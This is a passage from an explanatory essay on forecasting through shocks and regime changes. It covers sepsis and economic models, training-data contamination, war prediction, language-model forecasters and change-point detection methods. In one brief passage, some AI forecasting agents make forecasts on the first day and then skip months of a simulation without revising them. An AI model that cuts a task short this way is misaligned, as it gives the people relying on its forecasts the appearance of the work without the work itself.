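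Epic has since released a second version. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2026 study of 227,091 hospital stays, the new version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. Given one patient who develops sepsis and one who does not, it scores the patient who develops sepsis higher 82–92% of the time. Even so, most alerts were false, and accuracy varied widely between institutions.

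That measure can also make the model look better than it does on the ward. The usual method takes each patient's highest score before sepsis begins, but staff see many scores and have to react to each as it appears. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) calculated an AUC of 0.86 with the usual method but only 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately (0.5 is no better than chance). The new version may well be an improvement, but neither study shows how it would perform if a new disease appeared.

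### Foundation models across the 2020 break

Most time-series foundation models appeared after the pandemic began, so researchers have had to test them on it in retrospect. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2025) tested seven versions of three models (TimeGPT, Chronos and Moirai), without further training, on New Zealand's economic growth from 1999 to 2024. The data included one series for the whole economy and one for each of three sectors. Each quarter, the models forecast a series' year-on-year growth for the next quarter from that series' history alone. The study compared them with a "no change" forecast and ARIMA, a standard statistical method that uses a series' past values and errors.

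The table gives average errors for the services sector, in percentage points of growth.

| Forecaster | 2017–19 | 2020–22 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.33 | 5.11 | 15-fold |
| ARIMA | 0.27 | 5.00 | 19-fold |
| Moirai (large) | 0.14 | 1.81 | 13-fold |

Moirai's errors were much smaller than those of the "no change" forecast in both periods, and Jetwiriyanon and colleagues describe the foundation models as broadly resilient. But Moirai's error grew by almost as large a factor as that of the "no change" forecast, so most of its lead during the pandemic existed beforehand.

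The pandemic period also contains only 12 quarters, and no foundation model beat the "no change" forecast by a statistically significant margin in any of the four series during that period. Year-on-year growth is especially hard for that baseline to predict, because a lockdown lowers the growth figure in the quarter when it happens, then raises it a year later, when that quarter becomes the basis for comparison.

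The researchers also compared Moirai with two models from New Zealand's central bank. Moirai had the smallest typical error, but the difference between it and the central bank's models was not statistically significant. The comparison ended in early 2019, so it provides no evidence about which model would have forecast more accurately during the pandemic.

The foundation models also tended to overshoot just after the shock eased, and their prediction intervals stayed too wide for some time. Jetwiriyanon and colleagues suggest using recent errors to correct the forecasts or lightly retraining the models on new data.

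A model's growing lead over other methods can be misleading in the same way, because the lead can grow when the other methods get worse. *Nonlinear and Heavy-Tailed Predictability in Transition-Energy Financial Markets* (Gnandi, Pokou and Sadefo Kamdem, 2026) combined a statistical model with a neural network to forecast returns on six funds, including oil, solar and technology funds. The combined model's advantage over other methods was largest during COVID-19 and the energy shock linked to the war in Ukraine. That result is still useful to someone choosing between methods.

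*Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) is a larger test, comparing how well nine foundation models and eight econometric models predict market volatility, meaning how much prices move. It covered 40 American stocks, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. The main benchmark, Log-HAR, predicts volatility from its averages over the past day, week and month. Brini re-estimated it daily on the latest 1,000 trading days, while the foundation models received recent data but no further training.

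Six of the nine foundation models failed to beat Log-HAR at any forecast length (one day, one week or one month). Only Tiny Time Mixers (TTM), the smallest model in the study, beat it at all three, by 1.1–1.6%. Averaging TTM's forecasts with Log-HAR's worked about as well as the best single model, because the two made different errors.

Brini then split the results at March 1, 2020. Log-HAR's average squared error at least doubled after that date at every forecast length. Much of this increase reflects higher volatility, since a 10% miss is larger in absolute terms when prices are moving more. When the score was based instead on the ratio between actual and forecast variance, Log-HAR's loss fell slightly for forecasts one day ahead, from 0.205 to 0.192, but rose from 0.353 to 0.548 for forecasts one month ahead.

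The ranking of models mostly held, with one exception. Before March 2020, versions of the benchmark that used extra measurements of price movements within each day had the lowest losses. Afterwards, they were among the least accurate for forecasts one day and one week ahead. Brini attributes this to the extra measurements being noisier when volatility is high.

However, the later period runs until January 2026, and the crash of early 2020 takes up only a few weeks of those almost six years. The averages therefore reflect how well the models performed in the new conditions over the long run, and can't be used to judge which ones were useful in the first fortnight.

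### Models that may have seen the answer

A model pretrained on data that include the pandemic can appear robust to it even if it forecasts new shocks poorly. With an ordinary statistical model, researchers can leave out all data after the forecast date, but a foundation model released in 2024 may already contain information about 2020, even if researchers give it only data up to February of that year.

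This contamination can be direct, when the test series itself was in the training data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) traced the data behind 22 foundation models and identified 401 datasets, of which only 6% had never appeared in any model's pretraining or fine-tuning. Overlaps are easy to miss because people rename, rescale and republish the same data. For example, the "Elecdemand" dataset was the Australian electricity demand dataset divided by 1,000. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) points out that developers do not always disclose their training data, so outsiders often can't check for overlaps.

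Contamination can also be indirect. In an example from Meyer and colleagues, a model trains on the German stock index, the DAX, through the COVID-19 crash, then forecasts the American S&P 500 over the same weeks. The S&P 500 was not in its training data, but the model can reproduce the shape of the crash because both indices fell and recovered together. To prevent this, researchers would have to remove every series that the same shock affected from the training data, not just the test series.

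Training on data from 2020 could help a model forecast another sudden fall with a quick rebound. But a good score on the pandemic would then show that the model recognises a pattern from its training data. After a nuclear detonation that destroyed a port, the same training might lead it to forecast a rebound that could not happen.

Brini tested for contamination using the date on which each model's file of trained weights last changed. The model can't have learned from anything later, so if it had benefited from seeing the test data, its performance relative to models that couldn't have seen the data should drop after that date. Brini compared the foundation models with four econometric models, because each of those was estimated only on the 1,000 days before its forecast. Brini found no statistically significant change in any of the 27 comparisons, which covered nine foundation models at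 three forecast lengths.

This is reasonable evidence that contamination does not explain the overall results. It is much weaker evidence about the pandemic, because the 2020 crash came before all of the dates, which range from February 2024 to October 2025. A model that had memorised a few weeks of 2020 would gain too little over several years for the comparison to detect. For one model, the test also had only 83 trading days of later data.

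Brini gives other reasons to doubt that contamination matters much. Most foundation models performed worse than Log-HAR, and the one that outperformed it has the least capacity to memorise data. The known training collections also contain no volatility calculated from five-minute prices. The last argument is weaker against indirect contamination, since a model could learn the timing of the crash from other series.

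The cleanest solution is to register forecasts before the outcomes exist, so the outcomes can't be in the training data. This is the purpose of *TS-Arena* (2025), a live testing platform. But a live test can't cover past shocks, so researchers would have to wait for the next one.

### War after a long peace

The difficulty of predicting onset is clearest in war forecasting. Countries with recent violence are much more likely to have violence next year, so a model can score well by predicting that existing wars will continue, even if it misses new ones.

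Suppose 30 of 180 countries are at war. Over the next year, two of them make peace and two others go to war. A rule that predicts no change will be right about 176 countries, or 98%, but will miss both new wars. In 2022 the economists Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh called this the hard problem of conflict prediction. Past violence predicts conflict well where it is recent, but helps little in countries that have long been peaceful, where a warning would be most valuable.

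Mueller and Rauh looked for other signals by using a machine-learning model to summarise the topics of more than four million newspaper articles. Most of the warnings would still be false, as with alarms about nuclear war. If a model correctly predicted one of the two new wars in the example and raised false alarms for 5% of the other 148 peaceful countries, about seven of its eight alarms would be wrong. Acting on the alarms could still be worthwhile if prevention costs much less than war, so Mueller and Rauh weigh the cost of intervening against the cost of a conflict.

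It is also difficult to forecast how large a war will be. Some early-warning systems, including ViEWS, run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, forecast the number of deaths as well as the chance of fighting. The difference mattered when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Fighting in the Donbas region had continued since 2014, but by 2021 it was killing relatively few people. A forecast that Ukraine would still have an armed conflict in 2022 would have been correct, but it would have given no warning of a war that killed tens of thousands of people that year.

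A model based mainly on recent deaths would have forecast continued low-level fighting right up to the invasion. Within a few months, its forecasts would have become much more accurate because its input would have included the high death counts. After a ceasefire, its forecasts would stay too high for a while for the same reason. Its average error over several years might look acceptable even though it had failed to predict the invasion.

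The American government had publicly warned of a Russian invasion of Ukraine for weeks, partly because of Russian troop movements near the border. Such warnings appear in news reports but not in counts of past deaths. This is one reason to test whether language models do better than numerical models in a war, such as the one in Iran in 2026.

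## Do language-model forecasters handle shocks better?

Language-model forecasters can respond to a shock as soon as they can read about it, which most numerical models cannot do. On ordinary questions, the best are now about as accurate as top human forecasters. There is much less evidence that they can predict a shock's effects, and several tests suggest that they misjudge how large those effects will be.

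### Level with the best human forecasters

The main comparison comes from ForecastBench, a continuously updated test of AI systems against superforecasters. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system was the most accurate of these. If it were exactly as good as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time.

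On September 5, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars.

Both results have weaknesses. The superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate their accuracy to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a frozen human baseline, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a financial interest in the answer. The Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck can have a large effect on the result. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournament successes to exhibition results. Still, its author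 no longer holds the view, published a year earlier, that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people.

### How a system makes a forecast

Most of these systems are general-purpose language models inside a program that guides their research. Cassi's program generates sub-questions and search queries, retrieves recent material and filters out what is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning and produces a final probability.

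Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a similar system, from the company FutureSearch, whether respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within five minutes, and for $8, the system sent out subagents (copies of the model with separate research tasks), collected 212 sources and estimated a 7% chance. Its reasons included 50 years of failed attempts at a cold vaccine and the number of separate things that would all have to go right. Preseen's system gave 8.8% and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. This agreement is some evidence that the method works, but all three forecasts could be wrong for the same reason.

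Past failures of this kind supply a base rate, and language-model forecasters have their largest advantage in finding base rates. Telling the Future argues that people often fall back on judgement because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI can look up the history behind almost every part of a forecast.

Averaging several runs of the system also helps. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that the mean of a few runs was more accurate on average than a single run. Suppose three runs give 50%, 70% and 90%. If the event happens, their Brier scores average 0.117, but the averaged forecast of 70% scores 0.090. If it doesn't happen, the figures are 0.517 and 0.490. Averaging improves the score by 0.027 either way because it cancels random differences between runs. It doesn't correct mistakes that all the runs share, such as relying on the same false report of a second nuclear explosion.

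A language model can take in news of a shock without being retrained. The electricity network described earlier had no input that could represent a nuclear detonation, but a language model can read that a bomb has exploded and which ports have closed. However, it still infers the consequences from what it learned in training, and it depends on news reports, which could be scarce or wrong in the first hours.

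Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, measured how much reading the news helps. They had 12 models forecast 230 Polymarket events from the spring of 2026 at several dates each, with access only to articles published by then. The average Brier score fell from 0.670 in the first third of an event's life to 0.606 in the last third. Without research tools it stayed near 0.769, about what a forecaster would get by giving every answer the same probability. (These scores add up the errors on all the possible answers, so they run higher than scores for yes-or-no questions.)

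### Why the scores say little about shocks

Most benchmark questions resolve soon and under ordinary conditions. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, the ForecastBench questions resolved by spring 2026 skewed towards the shortest horizons. The Metaculus Cup has a horizon of about four months. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) tested models on 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi, of which 76% were sports and 7% were politics.

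An average over such questions can hide a complete failure in a crisis. Suppose a shock affects 10 questions out of 1,000, and two systems both score 0.15 on the other 990. On the 10 affected questions, one scores 0.20 and the other 0.80, which is much worse than guessing. Their overall scores are 0.1505 and 0.1565, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

Separate scores for the questions a shock affected would help. Choosing questions for their surprising outcomes would bring back the forecaster's dilemma, so it would be fairer to choose by date, for example by scoring every question that was open on the day a war began. The institute's July results instead split questions by whether they came from prediction markets or were generated from data series. Ye and colleagues come closest to a breakdown by news. They found that scores improved between one forecast date and the next by 0.071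 in the quarter of cases with the most new evidence and by only 0.007 in the quarter with the least.

Another limitation of ForecastBench's market questions is that forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked whether any of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11 had improved on that price. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of comparisons. Relying on the price is sensible in normal times, but there may be no price after a shock. Polymarket, for example, withdrew its nuclear market within days of the attack on Iran.

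### When more capable models do worse

The most direct evidence on regime changes is discouraging. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave language models the start of a numerical series and asked for a range of possible future values. In one test, the models were given 60 steps of a simulated epidemic growing exponentially, with no warning that a public-health intervention would later make infections fall.

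Models that scored higher on general AI benchmarks made less accurate forecasts when a series grew exponentially and then fell. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62, where −1 means that the order is exactly reversed. The correlation was +0.61 when the series grew in a straight line before a similar fall. The more capable models detected the exponential growth and extended it further, which raised the top of their forecast ranges but hardly moved the bottom.

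Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern for COVID-19 cases, American house prices before the crash and 12 episodes of hyperinflation. They chose those cases because the trend broke, so the results do not show how often the problem occurs. They also tested models on 1,339 measles seasons in US states between 1928 and 1962, without selecting for severity. More capable models made better forecasts two weeks ahead but worse ones 16 weeks ahead.

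Brier scores on yes-or-no questions did not reveal the problem, and the more capable models even scored better. Suppose the question is whether cases will exceed 1,000, and the outcome is 500. A model that confidently predicts 2,000 cases and one that confidently predicts 2 million will get the same bad score, although the second forecast would do far more damage to a hospital's plans.

These models mostly received only numbers and could not search for news. Telling them the country and date reversed the pattern for COVID-19, but they may have recalled what happened in 2020. It made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 separate checks. A model's written explanation can mention a possible break that its numbers don't allow for. In one forecast for Brazil in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise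 prices, but its forecast still followed the trend, and its central estimate was about seven million times too high.

### Eleven moments in the Iran war

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested language models on a real shock, the war that began with the American and Israeli attack on Iran on February 28, 2026. They chose 11 moments between February 27 and March 6, including the first strikes, Qatar's halt to gas production and the appointment of a new supreme leader in Iran. They wrote 42 questions with checkable answers and put them to five models whose training had ended before the war.

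For each moment, the models received articles that 12 news outlets had published between February 1 and the event. The pool grew from 158 articles to 1,787, and the researchers dropped the oldest when the text exceeded about 120,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). They asked each question separately and gave it at least a week to resolve.

The score was 1 minus the average gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so always saying 50% would score 0.50.

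| Theme | Questions | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 |
| Escalation and spread to other countries | 13 | 0.67 |
| Economic effects | 9 | 0.79 |
| Leadership and political signals | 7 | 0.67 |
| All | 42 | 0.72 |

The five models' overall scores ranged from 0.63 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Gemini 3.1 Flash and Qwen 3.5. Li and colleagues conclude that models are more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on ambiguous political ones.

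The sample is too small to establish a real difference between the economic and escalation scores. Even if the questions were independent, the standard error of the gap would be about 0.09, and the gap is only about 0.12. Much of the gap comes from one question, on whether Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments. The models gave this an average probability of 82%, and Iran had not withdrawn by the cutoff. The questions also all concern one war, so a single development could settle several of them.

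The score rewards exaggeration. If an event has a 70% chance, an honest forecast of 70% scores 0.58 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.70. Li and colleagues acknowledge that assertive answers can inflate the results, and they treat the scores as secondary to their reading of the models' reasoning. They also give no score for human forecasters or for a simple rule such as answering 80% every time, so it is hard to judge how good 0.72 is.

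The question about nuclear weapons shows that a high score can mean little. The models' estimates of the chance that nuclear weapons would be used in the conflict ranged from 3% to 15% and averaged 9%. These estimates scored 0.91, one of the best results in the study, but a forecast of zero would have scored a perfect 1.

Some answers were hard to reconcile. On February 27, Gemini gave a 75% chance that the United States would strike Iran directly and a 65% chance that it would put sanctions or diplomacy ahead of military action. The second question asked whether the United States "could" do so, which may have raised the estimate.

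The information limits also seem to have failed at least once. When the researchers asked whether Iran would retaliate for the first strikes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a probability of 95%. Its reasons included Iranian missile attacks that had already happened and the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader, which the study's timeline dates to March 3. This probably happened because news sites had updated some articles after their original publication dates. Such updates may have improved other answers too.

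As the war went on, all five models moved from predicting quick containment towards predicting a drawn-out conflict that economic pressure and weapons shortages would eventually wind down. Claude initially predicted a ceasefire framework within two to eight weeks, but by March 6 it predicted one in six to twelve. Qwen and Kimi K2.5 initially predicted that the fighting would ease within two to six weeks, but by March 6 they predicted four to eight, followed by a frozen conflict. None of the five predicted a world war.

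This shows that the models could revise their account of a war within days, without retraining. It could also mean that they started out too optimistic, since a good forecaster's revisions should not keep going in the same direction, but one war is not enough to tell. The study supports the modest conclusion that models can turn a large, messy collection of news into a sensible analysis of a crisis. But this crisis followed weeks of military build-up, and a smuggled nuclear weapon might give no such warning.

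### Do they revise enough?

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) used a benchmark called EvolveCast to test whether language models revise their forecasts by the right amount after reading news. The benchmark has 1,613 pairs, each matching a Metaculus question with a news article. Models gave a probability before and after seeing the article, and the researchers compared the change with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast over the same period.

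The models' revisions were generally too small, and they matched the community's direction (up, down or no change) only 22–35% of the time, about as often as random guessing. When the researchers asked for the direction alone, without probabilities, the best model was right 49% of the time. The larger models were less accurate when given the whole sequence of articles than when given just the latest one.

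The method may explain part of this. The models answered on a scale of 1 to 10, so they could not express a small change, while any movement in the community's forecast counted as up or down. A model that stayed at 6 while the community went from 60% to 61% was marked wrong. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a newer study of how models update probabilities, points out that Yuan and colleagues also did not control which way each article should have pushed the forecast. The models were also very small by current standards, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

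Stronger models do better, but they still lag behind people. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed January to March 2026 one day at a time for AI agents, which read the news and revised their answers to 330 questions. The best agent, GPT-5.5, ended with 25% of its top answers correct on questions where it had to come up with the possible answers itself. Its forecasts of who would become Nepal's prime minister moved in the same direction as Polymarket's prices, but later. On a few other questions, its forecasts moved before the market did.

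Some failures by language-model agents would matter a great deal in a crisis. In early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen agents made forecasts on the first day and then skipped through the following months without revising them, until the researchers changed the instructions. Several models treated their own old notes as established fact, which led to overconfident mistakes. After a nuclear detonation, an agent that trusted its note from the previous week calling a port "reliable" could do real harm.

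The replay by Ye and colleagues also showed a gap between models and people. Over the life of an event, the models' average score improved by 0.064, while the market's improved by 0.159, from 0.597 to 0.438. Traders may have had information missing from the models' news archive, so this comparison does not measure skill alone. Keeping notes between dates cut the cost of research but improved the forecasts of only 6 of the 12 models.

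### What if a weapon is detonated?

Anyone planning for a nuclear detonation needs conditional forecasts, because ordinary forecasts mostly reflect a world without a detonation. Suppose the chance of a detonation next year is 1%, and a major port has a 90% chance of closing if there is a detonation and a 1% chance otherwise. The overall chance of closure is about 1.9%, which doesn't help someone deciding where to send ships after an explosion.

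A good record on ordinary questions would not reveal an error in the conditional forecast either. If a system wrongly put the chance of closure after a detonation at 45%, its overall forecast of closure would fall only from 1.9% to 1.4%. Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because most conditions never happen.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead by mixing the effects of an event with the effects of whatever led to it. A nuclear attack by a state would probably follow a crisis that had already raised the oil price, so a forecast of the oil price "if a weapon is detonated" would include the effects of both the crisis and the bomb. Such a forecast estimates P(Y | X), the probability of Y in worlds where X happens. Planners preparing for a smuggled bomb that explodes without warning need something closer to P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone makes X happen and leaves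 everything before it unchanged.

Conditional questions ask how likely one event is if another happens. An article in Astral Codex Ten reports that language models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them in about mid-2025. Experts at the institute thought models were still behind top superforecasters but expected gradual improvement, and they were preparing a larger test.

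Researchers can get around the scoring problem by using a simulated world that they can run twice. In Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which civilisations build cities, trade and fight, they can save a game, change one thing and let both versions continue to see its effect directly. Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) did this in *ForecastBench-Sim* by giving a civilisation 500 extra gold or switching its government to a republic. All nine models in the main comparison made better forecasts when told about the change. Lee and colleagues describe these experiments as demonstrations, not a full test.

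In October, *CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reported less favourable results from a larger experiment, which tested 11 models on changes to treasuries, cities, diplomatic attitudes and other features of the game. Most models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance but predicted their size badly. Nine of the 11 scored below −0.3 in the standard setting, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is the score for predicting no effect. They shifted their forecasts as much after trivial changes as after real ones.

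These models overreacted, whereas the small ones in EvolveCast revised their forecasts too little. This may be because a prompt that announces a change leads a model to look for consequences, while it may treat one more news article as background. A planner who asks about a nuclear detonation therefore has more reason to trust the answer on whether fuel prices would rise than on how much they would rise.

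Better background knowledge helped. GPT-5.6 Sol scored +0.13 when given extra tools and a manual of the game's rules and typical patterns. Nobody could write an equally reliable manual for the economy after a nuclear attack. Freeciv's rules also stay the same throughout a game, so these experiments test whether models can trace the effects of a change through a stable system, whereas a regime change would alter the system itself.

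### A 5% forecast that came true

AI progress is another test, because it has been faster than its history would suggest. According to the same Astral Codex Ten article, leading human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave only about a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. In November, a proof made with AI settled one of them, the Riemann hypothesis.

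The forecasters may just have been unlucky, and a single miss is not enough to judge a method. Forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, but those misses are not independent, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests. If one trend was faster than expected, it would have made many forecasts wrong together, and the next surprise could be in the other direction.

The other explanation is that the usual method fails on this subject. Good forecasters start from a base rate and adjust it slightly for what is different now. Mathematicians solved one Millennium Problem in the 26 years from 2000 to 2025, which implies a rate of about 4% a year, or 7% by Laplace's rule. That is close to the forecast, although it doesn't prove the forecasters worked this way. Those years came almost entirely before AI could do research mathematics, so they were a poor guide to 2026. The old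 port model had the same flaw when it kept predicting a return to 100.

One result can make one of these explanations more likely without settling which is right. Suppose someone began with a 20% chance that the method was badly biased, so that AI advances given a 5% chance happened 30% of the time. The proof would raise that 20% to 60%. A second miss also suggests bias, since Metaculus forecasters had given only a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. But the two misses are related, so the second adds less evidence than a miss on an unrelated subject would.

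Asking a model to assume faster progress does not fix the problem. The institute's experts expected that a forecasting system prompted to adopt a fast-progress view would raise its probabilities on all AI questions without working out what the view implied. New forecasts can show whether 2026 was bad luck. If it was, forecasts of AI progress made after November should turn out too high about as often as too low. If they keep turning out too low, the forecasters are still relying on past patterns that no longer apply.

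## How can a system detect that conditions have changed?

A system can detect a change by checking whether its forecast errors, inputs and data feeds still behave as they did. A large shock usually shows up within one or two observations, but an alarm gives little information about what has changed. If the event is very rare, most alarms that no independent source has confirmed will be false.

### Adding up weak evidence

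Change-point detection means deciding, as data arrive, whether the process that generates them has changed. A standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It compares two descriptions of the data, one for normal conditions and one for the change it is meant to catch. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set out the procedure:

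1. For each new observation, calculate the log-likelihood ratio. This is the logarithm of how many times more probable the observation is under the changed conditions than under the normal ones.
2. Add it to a running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, h.

Without the reset, a long quiet period would push the total far below zero, and new evidence would first have to bring it back up to zero.

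In the earlier port example, cargo fell permanently after month 3, and the model's forecasts were then 20 too high on average. Suppose the model's usual errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 20. A CUSUM designed to detect a shift in the average error from 0 to 20 then adds error/20 − 0.5 to its running total each month.

| Month | Forecast too high by | Log-likelihood ratio | Running total |
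|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 22 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | −16 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 32 | +1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 8 | −0.1 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 42 | +1.6 | 2.6 |

Setting h to ln 1000, or about 6.9, guarantees an average of at least 1,000 observations before a false alarm. After the break, the total rises by an average of 0.5 a month, so the alarm comes after about 14 months.

More generally, the average delay is roughly h/D, where D is the average log-likelihood ratio per observation after the change (the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new conditions from normal ones). For a bell curve whose average moves by k standard deviations, D is k²/2. The port's break was a shift of one standard deviation, so D was 0.5. If the port's usual errors had a standard deviation of 4, the same break would be a shift of five standard deviations, D would be 12.5, and the alarm would usually come after one observation.

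Making false alarms much rarer adds surprisingly little delay. Raising the guaranteed average time between them from 1,000 observations to a million only doubles the threshold h, so detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes 28 observations instead of 14. In 1971, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes, the mathematician Gary Lorden proved that CUSUM's worst-case delay can hardly be improved when false alarms are rare. Later proofs showed that a slightly modified version is exactly optimal.

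These results assume independent observations and known distributions before and after the change. Nobody knows the distribution after an unmodelled shock in advance, though a rough guess often works. For example, a CUSUM tuned to errors of 20 will detect errors of 60 even sooner. But it will miss a rise in cargo, which requires a second CUSUM for the opposite direction, and it may miss a change in the port's rule that leaves the average error at zero.

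Large shocks are easy to notice but hard to interpret. An error of five standard deviations would set off an alarm whether the cause was a destroyed port, a one-day strike or a misplaced decimal point. The alarm means that the model of changed conditions fits the data better than the model of normal conditions, and both models may be wrong. Monitoring many series at once also produces more false alarms. If a system monitored 1,000 daily series and each averaged 1,000 days between false alarms, it would raise about one false alarm a day.

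### Estimating when the last change happened

CUSUM produces a yes-or-no alarm, whereas Bayesian online change-point detection produces a probability for each date on which the latest change could have happened. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) tracks the run length, which is the number of observations since the last change. The algorithm weights the probability of each possible run length by how well the data from that run alone predict the new observation. It then splits that probability between the run continuing and ending, using a chance of ending that the user chooses, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

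Suppose the user expects a change about once in 250 observations, and a new observation is 1,000 times more probable if a new run has just begun than if the old one continues. The odds of a change are then 1,000 to 249, a probability of about 80%. If the observation were only 100 times more probable, the probability of a change would be about 29%.

The algorithm also makes forecasts by averaging over all the run lengths, weighted by their probabilities. Once a change looks likely, the old data lose most of their influence and the forecast range widens, because the new run contains few observations. Adams and MacKay saw this in measurements from a borehole, where the drill passed abruptly from one layer of rock to another.

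This method has no built-in limit on false alarms. It does guarantee that its probabilities follow exactly from its assumptions, including how often changes happen and what new conditions might look like. The assumption about new conditions is the weak point in an unprecedented shock. If the port's planners assumed that any new average would be close to 100, a fall to zero would fit a new run almost as badly as the old one.

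Adams and MacKay also applied the method to daily returns on the Dow Jones stock index from July 1972 to June 1975. They marked three events on the chart, including the start of the oil embargo against the United States in October 1973 and President Nixon's resignation in August 1974. Matching dates by eye illustrates the method but does not test its accuracy. The algorithm received only returns, so even a perfectly timed detection could not have distinguished an oil embargo from a political scandal.

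### Betting that nothing has changed

CUSUM and the Bayesian method need a description of how the data are distributed, but conformal test martingales need only a score for how strange each observation is, such as the forecast error. The system ranks each new score among the earlier ones and turns the rank into a number between 0 and 1, called a p-value. If nothing has changed, every value in that range is equally likely.

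An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the p-values are not evenly spread. While nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the gambler can't expect to profit. Ville's inequality (1939) shows that the chance of the gambler's capital ever reaching c dollars is then at most 1/c. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an alarm that goes off when the capital reaches $100. The chance of it ever giving a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the system runs.

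The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the observations would be equally probable in any order. The three methods compare as follows.

| Method | Assumptions | Guarantee if they hold |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM with threshold h | Known distributions and independent observations | At least e^h observations on average before a false alarm |
| Bayesian change-point detection | Frequency of changes, and what each run could look like | Correct probabilities for the date of the last change |
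| Conformal test martingale with an alarm at c | Exchangeable observations until the change | At most a 1/c chance of ever raising a false alarm |

Vovk and colleagues tested martingales on models that predict wine quality. The models were trained on white wines and then scored red ones. The alarm was set to sound when the martingale reached $100. When the test used a neural network's signed errors, the median delay was 55 red wines. When it used only the size of the errors from a different kind of model, the median delay was 720, and in at least a quarter of runs the alarm never sounded during the 1,000 red wines. The sign helps because errors after a break tend to go in the same direction.

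Avoiding assumptions about the distribution makes the method slower to detect a huge shock. A rank can show that today's error is the largest so far, but not that it is fifty times larger than the previous record. The bets in the wine experiment could multiply the capital by at most 1.5 per observation, so going from $1 to $100 takes at least 12 observations. With monthly cargo data, that is a year, whereas a CUSUM based on good assumptions takes one month. Other betting rules can reach $100 in fewer observations.

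The gambler also tends to lose money during long quiet periods and must win it back before an alarm can sound. Vovk and colleagues fix this by comparing the capital with its lowest past level, as CUSUM does. This weakens the guarantee to an average of at least c observations before a false alarm. If the alarm doesn't come soon after a change, the new conditions also start to look normal, because a growing share of the earlier scores comes from after the change.

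Some changes do not need an alarm. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sepsis model whose patients become younger on average. If the model predicts well for young patients, an alarm would waste the staff's time. The method therefore reweights past cases to match the new mix of patients, and raises an alarm only if the errors still look abnormal. A second martingale monitors only the inputs. An alarm about the errors but not the inputs suggests concept drift, for example because a new microbe is unusually dangerous to children. If both alarms go off, the new patients may differ too much from the earlier ones for reweighting to help.

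This is a first step towards interpreting an alarm, although it only narrows the cause to a broad type. Early versions of the paper left out an assumption necessary for the theory. Prinster and colleagues report that the correction does not affect the experiments.

### When forecasts overlap

The exchangeability assumption is easy to break by accident with time-series foundation models. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) tested martingale monitors on three of these models, TiRex, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, using data on electricity, traffic, weather and electrical transformers. The models issued a new 96-step forecast at every step, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 target values. One unusual hour could therefore affect 96 scores in a row, and the monitor would count each score as new evidence.

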